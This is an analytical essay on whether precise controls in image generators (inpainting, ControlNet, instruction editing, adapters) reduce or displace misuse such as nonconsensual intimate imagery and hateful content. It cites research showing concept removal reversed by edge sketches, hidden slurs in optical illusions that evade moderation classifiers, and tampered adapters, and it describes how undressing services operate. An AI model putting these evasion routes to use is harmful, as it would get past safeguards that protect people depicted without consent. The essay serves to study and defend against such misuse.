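# Does Precise User Control of Generative Models Reduce Misuse or Move It Elsewhere?

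## How users steer image and language models, and where safety checks act

Generative models produce new text, images or video after training on large collections of existing material. Most people steer them with a prompt, a request in ordinary words. In the 2020s developers added finer controls. A user can give an image model a stick figure whose pose the new picture must match, paint over the part of a photograph that should change, or upload a picture and describe the edit. Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without changing the prompt, by adding a chosen vector to the model's internal activity while it runs.

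Illustrators, advertisers and abusers all use image controls every day. Developers of image tools are most concerned about nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or intimate images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Providers, the organisations that build a model or offer it as a service, respond with safety filters, which are checks that block a request or an output. It isn't obvious whether precise control helps or hurts these filters. A text filter doesn't check a pose drawn as a stick figure, but an uploaded photograph gives the provider evidence that no prompt would contain.

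### How noise becomes a picture

Most of the image tools that figure in documented abuse rest on diffusion models. To train one, a developer takes a picture, mixes random noise into it, and has a neural network guess the noise. The mixture follows a formula:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* falls from nearly 1, an almost clean picture, to nearly 0, pure static. The training score is the average squared difference between the guessed noise and the true noise. Once the guesses are good, the program can run in reverse, starting from static, guessing the noise, removing a little of it, and repeating, typically for 25 to 1,000 steps.

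Without guidance, this loop produces a plausible but unpredictable picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to steer it with a prompt, using cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. At every step, each patch of the unfinished picture computes a weight for every vector and takes in their weighted average. If the prompt is "a red car", the word "red" can therefore affect the patches where the car is forming. The paper also moved the loop from pixels to a compressed "latent" version of the image, which a separate network expands back into pixels at the end. If the compression shrinks each side eightfold, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid, so the loop needs much less computation. Stable Diffusion, the open model under many later tools, uses this design.

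Text prompts still give only loose control over the image. Changing "a picture of a cat" to "a picture of a black cat" can produce a different cat in a different room, because a small change to the prompt can lead the generation loop to a very different result. Most of the finer controls are meant to fix this.

### Inpainting

Inpainting regenerates only a masked region of an image and keeps the rest. The mask is a second image of the same size, with 1 wherever the picture should change and 0 wherever it should stay. At every pixel the result obeys one rule:

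output = mask × generated + (1 − mask) × original

If a pixel has brightness 200 in the photograph and 90 in the newly generated picture, the output is 1 × 90 + 0 × 200 = 90 inside the mask and 0 × 90 + 1 × 200 = 200, its original value, outside it. *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (Ackermann and Li, 2022) ends its algorithm with this calculation.

Pasting only once at the end would leave an obvious patch, so the program also applies the rule after every denoising step, using a copy of the original with the matching amount of noise added. At the next step, the network processes the whole half-finished picture and fits the new region to its surroundings. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) showed that this works with a model that wasn't trained for inpainting, whatever the shape of the mask. (Its mask marks the pixels to keep, so the mask's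 role is reversed from the formula above.) The basic method filled a hole in a picture of a dog with the right kind of fur, but the fur made no sense as part of the animal. *RePaint* therefore adds noise back and repeats the step, and the benefit levelled off after about ten repeats.

*BrushNet* (2024) contrasts step-by-step blending with a more direct method, in which developers retrain the model to take the mask and the masked photograph as extra inputs. The user need not draw the mask. In *ReFlex* (2025), the user picks a word from a description of the original picture, and the program finds where the model's attention to that word fell and turns that area into a mask for the same blending rule.

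The second half of the formula matters most for abuse because it copies everything outside the mask, which may include a person's face and bedroom, from the real photograph. The model therefore needs no information about the person's identity.

### Editing by instruction, and adapters

Instruction-based editing needs no mask: the user uploads an image and describes the change. No large collection of "before, instruction, after" examples existed to train such a model, so Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) created one for *InstructPix2Pix*. They wrote 700 edits by hand and used them to train the language model GPT-3 to write more. For the caption "girl with horse at sunset", one handwritten edit has an instruction to add a city in the background and a new caption describing the result. Stable Diffusion then generated an image for each caption, using a technique that keeps the two images alike,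 and the researchers removed poor pairs using an automatic score. The final dataset held 454,445 examples.

The model they trained on it makes its noise guess several ways: with no input, with the photograph alone, and with the photograph plus the instruction. It then combines the guesses:

guess = blank + image weight × (photo − blank) + text weight × (photo and instruction − photo)

Users can raise the image weight to keep the result closer to the upload, or raise the text weight to make the edit stronger, but they can't mark which part of the image to change.

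By 2025 a single model could both generate and edit images. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Black Forest Labs that converts an uploaded picture into tokens, the units the network processes, and appends them to the tokens of the picture it is making. Without an upload, it generates an image from the text alone. Its main selling point is that a person or character stays recognisable through a series of edits, which the team tested partly by running a face-recognition model on the pictures before and after.

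An adapter (LoRA) is a small file of extra weights that teaches a model a particular person, style or subject. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for language models. It freezes the large tables that hold a network's weights and trains small tables beside them. For a table of 1,000 × 1,000 entries, the small tables could be 1,000 × 8 and 8 × 1,000. Multiplying them gives a table of the full size, which the program adds to the frozen one. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The resulting file is easy to share, but someone has to collect pictures of the subject and run the training. Kontext needs only one reference photo and no training, and it returns a picture in three to five seconds.

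### Precision and ease of use

Precision is how closely a user can control the result, and ease of use is how little skill, time and equipment the user needs. Advertising treats the two as the same thing, and so does some research. Brooks and colleagues, for example, call instructions "expressive, precise, and intuitive to write". That is fair for picking out an object, but an instruction to make it afternoon leaves the placement of every shadow to the model. A mask specifies exactly where the change happens but not what goes there. A pose skeleton fixes the position of the limbs but takes some preparation.

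Models have become easier to use partly because newer ones understand people better. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion models with multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system. The study took 50 messy prompts from an internet forum and replaced the offensive words with harmless ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned garbled pictures 75.5% of the time, while none of the five multimodal models exceeded 5.5%. The comparison used no masks or skeletons; the newer models were better at handling the way people write.

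Precise controls affect what a determined user can make, while ease of use affects how many people can make anything at all. Abuse that takes only an uploaded photo and one typed sentence shows the danger of ease, and is weak evidence against precise controls such as pose skeletons. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI put its users' output at 4 billion images a week and promised them more precise editing.

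### Where a provider can check

A provider can filter unsafe material out of the training data before training a model. *MONET* (2026) documents an open set of training images. Its builders removed 1.29 million images that an earlier safety review had flagged, then another 1.19 million that at least one of several automatic detectors marked as unsafe, leaving about 118.6 million. They acknowledge that no filtering guarantees perfect coverage.

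Even thorough filtering of training data only partly reduces unsafe outputs. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares models of the same kind trained on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. Unsafe outputs fell from about 25% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe to about 16% when none were. However, a single classifier judged which training images were unsafe, and 14.7% of the images it passed were flagged by at least one of three others, so some of the remaining unsafe outputs may come from images it missed.

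Safety checks can next act on the prompt. *Not Safe for All* (2026) describes three common designs: a classifier that blocks a text when its score passes 0.5, a filter that measures how close the text is to a list of harmful concepts, and OpenAI's moderation service, which returns a separate score for each category of harm. In that study, all three received only the text.

A choreographer who wants a picture of a dancer on a stage in blue light can set the pose with structure control, which steers an image model with a map of the wanted layout, such as a skeleton, an edge drawing or a depth map. The best-known tool for this is ControlNet, an add-on network. Here the map is a skeleton of 18 body points, each with a horizontal and a vertical position, or 36 numbers in all. A filter that reads only the prompt receives none of them, so it gives "a dancer on a stage, blue light" the same score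 whether the dancer bows or stands on her hands. The provider could also examine the skeleton but would learn little, because the coordinates contain no information about the dancer's face or clothing.

An uploaded photograph can show the provider, before the model draws anything, that a request concerns a real person, roughly how old the person looks and what they are wearing. The provider often has to consider the photograph and the prompt together to understand the edit. A family snapshot breaks no rule by itself, and a request to change someone's clothes may come from a tailor. OpenAI now analyses uploads and prompts together to spot malicious edits, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A photograph can't show consent, since the same file could come from the woman in it or from her former partner.

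The provider can also inspect the finished image before showing it. This check can catch violations from any input, including the skeleton's 36 numbers, because by then they have become a visible pose. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, on prompts designed to provoke violations, the prompt check alone caught 77.2% of the violating images, the image check alone caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%.

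Accounts let a provider review a user's history as well as single requests. In its work on biological misuse, OpenAI combines automated review with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. The last stage is sharing, where provenance marks record that a file came from an AI tool. Providers attach these marks as metadata under the industry standard C2PA or as an invisible watermark in the picture. A provider that also runs the platform where people post can check more. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI ran safety models over users' comments as well as prompts and output frames.

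### What survives when the weights are open

All of this assumes that requests pass through the provider's servers. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and run the model elsewhere. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that others can deploy the model without oversight or safeguards, sometimes on consumer hardware, and that the developer can't withdraw every copy if a flaw is found later.

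| Check | What it works on | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Images, before training | Stays in the model, though further training can add what is missing |
| Post-training | The model's own tendencies | Stays in the model; adapters may weaken it |
| Prompt | The words | Runs only if the person operating the model keeps it |
| Uploaded image | The photograph, ideally with the instruction | Same as the prompt check |
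| Finished image | The result | Same as the prompt check |
| Account | Behaviour over time | Absent on a private computer |
| Sharing | The published file | Platforms and hosts can still act |

Post-training is the main protection a developer of open models can add. After a model has learned to generate images, the developer trains it further to suppress certain results. Batifol and colleagues did this in Kontext to counter non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. For the later FLUX.2 family, Black Forest Labs reports that post-training cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models. The company couldn't directly measure how well the protection holds against fine-tuning or adapters. It expects these methods to take an abuser more effort than with other models, which is plausible but not yet confirmed.

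The company relies on others for every safeguard outside the weights. It supplies filters, and the licence for its most capable open models requires deployers to use them. It also sends takedown requests to sites that misuse its models. Much then depends on hosts, the sites that distribute or run models made by others, such as Hugging Face and Civitai. How well an open model is protected in practice therefore varies with where it runs. An open model on a well-run hosted service may have every check in the table, while the same file on a laptop may have only the top two.

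### Accidents, abuse, and risk that moves

Users can get harmful output without intending it. Leng and colleagues note that an ambiguous or negatively phrased prompt can be enough to trigger it. Models also fill in whatever the user leaves unspecified. When Leng and colleagues asked for sexually explicit images in gender-neutral words, Bagel depicted women 80% of the time and Janus Pro 18%. Finer control should help prevent accidental harm because it leaves less for the model to fill in, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse and makes the model more useful to people who intend harm.

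The distinction also limits what test results can show. OpenAI's and Black Forest Labs' figures come from prompts that testers wrote to provoke violations, so they measure resistance to deliberate attempts. OpenAI warns that they do not reflect ordinary traffic. Leng and colleagues switched off every external filter for their main comparison, so it measured the models' own tendencies.

When a provider tightens a control, it reduces risk if there is less abuse, or less severe abuse, in total, and relocates risk if the abuse continues with a different input, tool, provider, responsible party or victim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use one image editor to make 100 abusive images a month and a new filter cuts that to 20. If 30 more now appear elsewhere, the total has fallen by 50, and 30 have moved. If 80 more appear elsewhere, the total is unchanged, and only the first company's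 record has improved.

Risk can move to another input, as when a filter blocks a word and the user supplies a picture instead. It can also move to another tool, as when a user leaves a guarded editor for a downloaded model or an undressing service, an app or site that turns a clothed photograph into a fake nude. Responsibility can shift to someone else while the number of images stays the same. A licence that requires deployers to run filters partly has this effect, because it gives thousands of strangers a duty that a closed provider would carry itself. The victim can also change, since blocking the names and faces of famous people does not protect a schoolgirl who is not on the list.

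Only the first kind of movement, between inputs, is likely to leave traces in a single provider's logs. If a user gives up on one service and succeeds on another, the logs of the service they left look the same as if they had stopped trying.

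## Pose, edge and depth control: ControlNet and FLUX

ControlNet lets the image model follow the choreographer's stick figure. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced it because poses and layouts are hard to put into words, so users kept revising their prompts after seeing each picture. Retraining Stable Diffusion on pictures paired with poses was risky because a big model retrained on too few examples tends to lose much of what it could do before. The largest collections of such pairs held about 100,000 examples, some 50,000 times fewer than the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. ControlNet avoids this loss by leaving the original model unchanged.

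### How ControlNet adds a map to a frozen model

An image model is a stack of blocks, each of which turns one grid of numbers, *x*, into another. ControlNet freezes a block, so that training can no longer change its weights, and makes a copy whose weights can still change. The copy receives the same grid as the original plus the user's map, *c*. The program then adds the copy's output to the frozen block's output:

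output = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

F is the frozen block and F′ is the trainable copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are connections that Zhang and colleagues call zero convolutions. Each one multiplies its input by weights and adds a constant, and the weights and constant all start at zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the block doubles its input and *x* is 3. The frozen block returns 6. Before training, Z₂ multiplies the copy's output by 0, so the total is 6 + 0 = 6, the same as without ControlNet. Suppose training then changes the weight in Z₁ to 0.5 and the weight in Z₂ to 0.1, and the map supplies *c* = 4. The copy now receives 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 and, if it still doubles its input, returns 10. Z₂ multiplies this by 0.1, so the map raises the total to 6 + 1 = 7 while the original weights stay the same.

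A connection that starts at zero can still change during training, because the correction to a weight depends on its input, and Z₂ receives the copy's output (6 in the example) from the first step. Once Z₂ has moved off zero, corrections reach Z₁ too. In the team's tests, the model produced good pictures throughout training and learned to follow the map quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps.

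Stable Diffusion's network has 25 blocks: 12 that compress the picture, one in the middle and 12 that expand it again. ControlNet copies the first 13 and feeds the copies' outputs into the expanding half. A small extra network shrinks the user's 512 × 512 pose, edge or depth map to the 64 × 64 grid on which the model works. During training, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the prompts with blanks so that ControlNet would learn to recognise content in the map itself. It can therefore draw a recognisable scene from a map without a prompt.

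A ControlNet add-on takes little data and computing power to train. For depth maps, the team used 200,000 images and trained for five days on one consumer graphics card, whereas the official depth-guided version of Stable Diffusion 2 took more than 12 million images and thousands of hours on a computing cluster. Twelve people who had practised telling the two models' images apart did barely better than chance. A ControlNet also works, without retraining, on the variants of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists publish. *Text2Thermal* (2026) still uses the design, to generate thermal images. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, counted more than 1,100 ControlNet versions on Hugging Face and showed that an add-on from a stranger can have been tampered with.

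### What each map fixes

| Map | What it records | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose skeleton | Positions of the joints | Stance, gesture, place in the frame | Face, age, build, clothing, setting |
| Edge drawing | Outlines | Contours of objects, clothing and often facial features | Colour, texture, light |
| Depth map | Distance of each point from the camera | Volumes, build, spacing of objects | Colour, patterns, flat markings |

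The maps differ in how much they reveal about a person. A skeleton traced from a photograph of a dancer would fit thousands of people. An edge drawing from the same photograph may keep enough of her features to suggest who she is, and a depth map keeps her build. A provider checking whether a request concerns a real person would learn most from the edge drawing, less from the depth map and almost nothing from the skeleton.

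ControlNet doesn't follow even a detailed map exactly. Zhang and colleagues gave it maps that divided a scene into labelled regions, then had a separate program identify those regions in the generated pictures. The overlap between the program's regions and the original maps was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The same program scored only 0.58 on real photographs, so part of the shortfall is the program's error.

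### FLUX Tools and Adobe's structure reference

Black Forest Labs brought these controls to its FLUX models in November 2024 as FLUX.1 Tools. Depth and Canny (named after an edge-detection method) steer the layout, Fill does inpainting, and Redux makes variations on an uploaded picture. The company published the weights of its "dev" versions and kept the stronger "pro" versions on its own servers. The dev licence forbids commercial use of the model, and the terms of use ban illegal content and nonconsensual nudity.

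There is little evidence on how well the tools resist misuse. Black Forest Labs reported safety gains for FLUX.2 by comparing whole models with earlier whole models. Those results include no figure for adapters, the case most relevant to structure control, although the company had also distributed Depth and Canny in that form.

Its later models, starting with Kontext, take pictures as a direct input. *RichControl* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares Kontext and another general editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, with its own method of structure control. The two editors often drifted from the layout in the map, which suggests that separate structure tools are still useful. The *RichControl* method needs neither training nor an add-on file. It runs the map through the image model, saves the internal activity this produces, and substitutes it for the corresponding activity while the new picture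 forms. It works on the open dev version of FLUX. Hosting sites can delete a harmful add-on, but this method gives them nothing extra to delete, because the control is just a way of running the base model.

Adobe took a more closed approach when it added Structure Reference to its image generator, Firefly, in March 2024. The user uploads a picture and the new image keeps its layout. Firefly runs on Adobe's servers, so the company can check the prompt, the upload and the result, and it attaches provenance data to the output. Adobe also says it trained Firefly on licensed and public-domain pictures, which should leave less unsafe material for any control to draw out. Adobe has publicly described what the feature does but not how often it fails, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

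### Does finer control prevent accidents?

The case that finer control prevents accidents assumes that users get closer to what they intended, and that harmful surprises then become rarer.

The first half of that argument has decent support. Zhang and colleagues asked 12 people to rank the results of five methods on 20 hand-drawn sketches, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet averaged 4.28 for fidelity to the sketch, against 2.31 and 3.28 for two settings of an earlier sketch-based method. Pang and colleagues asked 40 people to choose among four methods that need no training, and they chose *RichControl* 56% of the time.

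The same paper also found a drawback. On pose, edge, depth and surface-angle maps, ControlNet kept closer to the given structure than any of the eight other methods tested. But it often neglected the prompt, and it scored 0.30 on an automatic measure of image quality and fit to the prompt, while *RichControl* scored 0.90. If tighter control of layout weakens the effect of the prompt, that is a problem for the accident argument, because a careful user would rely on the prompt to specify that the person is an adult in a winter coat.

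None of these studies counted harmful pictures. A pose skeleton also doesn't specify the clothing, the build or, often, the sex of the person, and these are the details that go wrong in the typical accident, a sexualised image from a neutral request. When the prompt is vague, ControlNet fills in a subject from the shapes it receives. A researcher could easily test the effect directly by running a thousand harmless prompts with and without a map and counting the pictures that a reviewer flags. I would guess that the benefit is small and comes mostly from people making fewer attempts.

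### Does an add-on inherit the base model's protections?

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method for deepfakes and nonconsensual content. They add that because it is built on a large image model, it "can inherit these protections", meaning the safeguards of such models. They didn't test this, and whether it is true depends on the protection. A filter on the finished picture and the gaps left by filtered training data carry over as they would in any open model.

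Protections that developers train into the weights are less certain to survive the addition of ControlNet. ControlNet leaves those weights unchanged but adds a second term to their output, F(x), and safety training covered only F(x). Training that weakens the link between a word and an image may also do little when a user supplies the content as a pose, edge or depth map.

The most direct evidence comes from concept removal, also called unlearning, in which developers alter a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen thing. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, applied six published removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove four harmless things: churches, parachutes, gas pumps and English springer spaniels. They then tried to generate each object with a plain prompt, 100 varied prompts, an edge sketch through ControlNet, and a reference photograph.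 For the last two, they took 50 pictures of each object and generated five images from each. The table gives the share of images in which GPT-4o detected the object, averaged over the four objects.

| Removal method | Plain prompt | Varied prompts | Edge sketch | Reference photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 3% | 54% | 75% | 67% |
| SA | 11% | 49% | 72% | 46% |
| SalUn | 0% | 8% | 68% | 47% |
| UCE | 4% | 16% | 91% | 87% |
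| ESD | 1% | 16% | 87% | 82% |
| Receler | 0% | 2% | 68% | 56% |

Receler looks almost perfect when tested with text prompts alone, but the removed object reappeared in two thirds of the images when the model had a sketch to follow. Churches reappeared in more than 94% of the sketch-guided images with every method.

These numbers probably overstate the failure, because GPT-4o can recognize a church from its outline whatever the image model generates inside it, and the main sketch results include no figure for the unaltered model. Moon and colleagues did include that baseline in a second experiment. They added different amounts of noise to pictures of each object, had the models clean them up, and scored from 0 to 1 how readily the object returned. The unaltered model scored 0.93 and the six altered ones scored between 0.54 and 0.71, so removing the objects from the models partly worked.

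A smaller test suggests why. The team trained simple models on handwritten digits and removed one digit from each. When asked for the missing digit, models treated with the SA method never drew it. With no request, they drew it 9.1% of the time, close to the 10% expected from a model with no digit removed. SA had cut the connection between the request and the digit, but the models could still draw it. Other methods removed more of the digit itself, and with ESD the rate without a request fell to 1.7%.

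The team skipped sexual content to protect the researchers' mental health, though they expect their findings to extend to it. That is plausible, but the percentages can't be assumed to carry over, because an edge sketch contains most of what makes a church recognisable, while a pose skeleton contains very little of what makes a picture abusive.

Later benchmarks have done little to fill the gap. Most tests of concept removal use only text, according to *M-ErasureBench* (2025). That benchmark adds noisy starting points computed from an existing image and custom "words" that a user trains from pictures, but not structure maps. The nine measures in *eval-unlearn* (2026) cover erasure, resistance to adversarial attack, image quality and how much else the model retains.

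Add-ons can also make a model safer. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) presents SafePatch, an extra network that developers train on top of a frozen image model to steer it away from unsafe results. On one published set of adversarial prompts, 9% of images were measured as unsafe. On another, the figures were 6% for nudity and 24% for violence, though one of the classifiers used for such scores tends to overcount. Those tests used prompts, so they don't show how well SafePatch works when a user supplies a control map. It also helps only where the operator leaves it on, so it is more useful to a company running a service than to one publishing weights.

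### When the finished picture hides the problem

If the model's own protections fail, a provider can still inspect the resulting image. Inspection works for an unusual pose, which anyone can see in the picture, but much less well for optical illusions. These are a popular use of ControlNet, in which an image looks like, for example, a busy street up close and a word or symbol from across the room.

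In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether moderation systems detect hateful messages hidden in images. They combined 62 slurs and hate symbols with 30 ordinary scenes to generate 1,860 images. Three annotators found the message in 1,571 of them, and saw it immediately in 1,031 of those. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker blocked 3.0% of all 1,860 images.

The researchers then gave the 1,571 images to six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The best classifier, Q16, caught 21% of the hidden slurs and 25% of the hidden symbols, compared with 70% and 85% when the same messages were undisguised. GPT-4o recognised every undisguised message and almost none of the hidden ones. Some of the commercial classifiers did badly even on the undisguised messages, so structure control doesn't explain all of their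 failures.

Qu and colleagues trace the failure to the part of these systems that turns a picture into numbers, which responds to the details of the scene and misses the larger shape. The failure can be partly fixed. Blurring the image and raising its contrast before checking it lifted GPT-4o from 3% to 70% and Q16 from 21% to 82%. A detector trained for the task reached 94% accuracy on a test set of hateful and harmless illusions. Current vision-language models are newer than those in the study and may do better without help. Still, a provider that accepts maps can also easily check the map itself, where the message is undisguised.

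### Making a real person move

Pose control also works for video. A program extracts a skeleton from every frame of a reference clip, and a model then redraws a person from a still photograph in each of those poses. Extra layers in the model keep the frames consistent. Animate Anyone, which researchers at Alibaba presented in late 2023, works roughly this way. The movement comes from the clip and the identity from the photograph, so both the performer and the person pictured may have reason to object.

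A mild but well-documented case comes from India's 2024 general election. Clips spread online showing Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, dancing on a concert stage, with movements taken from a recording of someone else. Modi reposted his own clip and said he had enjoyed it. Kolkata police demanded to know who was behind an account that had shared Banerjee's. People disagree about whether the clips were misuse or satire, but neither politician had consented to them. The same technique would work with a private person's photograph and a far more harmful clip.

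A provider would have learned little from checking the skeletons in this case, but the photograph identified the politician and the reference clip showed what the politician would appear to do.

### How often abusers use skeletons and depth maps

The clearest record of structure control in real abuse concerns hateful images. Qu and colleagues cite a report that people had made and spread many illusions containing antisemitic and neo-Nazi symbols. Such images are made to show the symbol in the control map, which remains visible in the result.

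In documented cases of sexual abuse, by contrast, undressing services and the editing feature of Grok, the chatbot on X, start from an uploaded photograph and need little more than a click or a short sentence. The user has no reason to prepare a pose skeleton, since the photograph already fixes the pose.

That contrast may exaggerate the difference. A finished picture rarely shows whether a skeleton or depth map helped to produce it, and someone running an open model at home leaves no logs for investigators. A service could also extract a map from the upload automatically, without the customer seeing it. The known cases therefore show what abusers have to do, which is mostly upload a photograph, more clearly than what the software does for them.

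## Inpainting and the undressing services

Undressing software is older than the current image models. An app called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes in 2019, and its maker withdrew it after a public outcry. By 2025 more than 200 such tools did the same for people with no technical skill, according to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025). In between, image models had become able to redraw part of a photograph convincingly, and people had built websites around them where a customer only has to upload a picture and pay.

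### Two releases in 2022

OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept the model on its own servers. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported that it filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked the finished images, made users register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later found that some sexual images still got through, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular real people.

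Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 that August with open weights, a licence, a user agreement and a classifier meant to block sexual images. Once people had downloaded the model, the licence was hard to enforce and they could turn off the classifier. The model was trained on LAION-5B, a loosely filtered collection of web images that contained a substantial amount of sexual material, including CSAM. Stability AI published no results from testing the model for NCII. Within months, online communities had formed around making NCII with it.

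DALL-E 2 also offered inpainting, within OpenAI's rules on what users could upload, which makes it harder to blame precise control for misuse. The difference was that OpenAI could look at each request.

A single pair of releases can't show which of OpenAI's choices mattered most, since DALL-E 2 had cleaner training data, working filters, user accounts and closed weights all at once. Later evidence suggests that clean training data does little by itself once the weights are public. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content out of the training data for Wan, its open video model. Yet *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) traced 66.5% of the abusive videos it collected from the forum 4chan to Wan, using a commercial detector that guesses which model made a clip. Users can train an open model further on the material its developers left out.

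Kamachee and colleagues also found that Wan was the most common of ten families of open video models when they searched online communities. On the hosting site Civitai and an archive of its content, Wan accounted for 62% of the search hits for sexual models and 41% of the hits for other models. Among videos posted on Civitai, Wan's share was nearly the same for sexual videos (94%) as for the rest (91%). Part of Wan's lead in abuse therefore comes from being the most popular open video model overall.

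### From developer to customer

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer publishes a model's weights and hosts distribute them. Hobbyists modify the model and upload their versions, sometimes through several rounds, and other people build apps on the results for customers who never handle the model themselves. Kamachee and colleagues argue that pressure on developers and hosts would do the most good, because there are few of them and a great many customers.

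It took more than Stable Diffusion to produce the undressing industry. At first people mostly used it to make sexual images of celebrities. In September 2022 researchers published DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model one person's appearance from three to five pictures. Inpainting needed only one ordinary photograph. Once volunteers added friendlier interfaces and ready-made settings, a school yearbook picture or a family snapshot was enough, and the person in it didn't have to be famous.

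The audience for these services grew quickly. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 providers whose websites drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* reports almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The two counts cover different sites, so they don't show a decline, but both show that a few dozen sites can reach a large audience.

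### What the sites sell

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest look at the sites themselves. The team gathered names from campaign groups and from "top ten" articles found through a search engine until no new ones turned up. They found 24 websites, 20 of which still worked in July 2024. The researchers went through each one as a new customer would and recorded what it offered. Two of them coded the first ten sites separately and agreed closely. The team uploaded no photographs because they thought it wrong to give anyone's picture to such a business, so their figures describe what the sites advertised, and some results may have been worse than advertised.

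Eighteen of the 20 sites offered automatic undressing. One of the other two sold face swaps, and the last had a human "expert" do the work with AI tools. Nine sites let customers depict the person in the photograph in a sexual act or position chosen from a menu. Five let them change the person's clothing, for example to lingerie, and a few let them alter the person's body.

That menu of positions is the closest these sites come to pose control, but it is much coarser because customers can only pick from a short list. The audit covered only what customers can see, so it can't show whether the sites use a pose map to produce those positions.

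Across the 19 automated sites, the cheapest paid tier averaged $0.31 an image, and the lowest price was $0.06. The site with the human expert charged $20, about 65 times the automated average.

The sites were also set up to spread. Eight ran affiliate programmes, and those that stated a rate paid between 25% and 50% of the revenue from new customers. Five sold access to their model through an API, which lets another site's software use it, so a buyer could open a new undressing site without having a model. Closing one site may therefore leave several others running on the same model. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, which draws on monitoring between August 2025 and March 2026, describes the services as adaptive despite regulation and social media moderation. They still depend on ordinary businesses. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed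 85 sites and found that mainstream infrastructure providers continued to serve them. In Gibson and colleagues' sample, 17 sites took cryptocurrency, eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards.

Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in images of women. Ten said in their terms of service that customers need the consent of the person pictured, and seven of those also raised this with customers before they generated an image, but none checked for consent. Seven sites required the person pictured to be an adult, but only in their terms. Such rules do not reduce abuse, but they shift responsibility on paper from the business to the customer.

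Gibson and colleagues point out that real checks exist elsewhere in the adult industry. Producers of commercial pornography keep identity documents for performers, and some adult platforms match faces in uploads against verified identities. An undressing site that did the same would lose most of its customers if they mainly want images of people who haven't agreed. Evidence on motives suggests that many do. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) examined requests for such images and found that control and power drove them more fundamentally than sexual gratification, and that publicly humiliating the woman was a common aim.

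### Ordinary apps that do the same job

A face-swap app puts the face from one photograph onto the body in another, and it doesn't need a mask or a prompt. People mostly use these apps for jokes, but if the second photograph shows a naked body, the result is a fake nude.

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested how many apps would allow that. They found 420 apps by searching the Apple and Google app stores for "face swap". Of these, 155 worked on the test devices and let the user supply both pictures. In each, the researchers tried four pairs of images, covering a man and a woman with lighter and darker skin. The people pictured were all AI-generated, so the test exposed no real person.

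| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all four pairs | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) | 109 of 155 (70%) |
| Accepted some | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Refused all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The test was easy to pass because the naked body was in the upload, where an ordinary nudity filter could have caught it before processing. When someone asks an undressing site to alter a holiday photo, by contrast, the upload is innocuous and only the result shows the abuse. Thirty apps refused every pair, so at least some developers can run such a check. Some others displayed a warning against explicit content but completed the swap anyway.

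Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store rules explain the difference between the platforms. Google requires apps that offer generative AI to block restricted content, while Apple had no specific rule. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it. Even with Google's rule, most of the Android apps accepted all four pairs. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. Filters were unreliable, and half of the 16 inconsistent apps failed only on people with darker skin.

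None of the apps described itself as a tool for making nudes. App stores that remove undressing apps based on how they advertise would therefore leave up 109 apps that can make nudes with a picture the user finds elsewhere.

### Who the targets are

Cui and colleagues studied how people use these tools by collecting 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, on a 4chan board where users ask for sexual images of real people and others make them. They sorted the files with a series of automatic classifiers, which left 24,105 items (15,902 images and 8,203 videos). They included the videos without checking each one because more than 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content.

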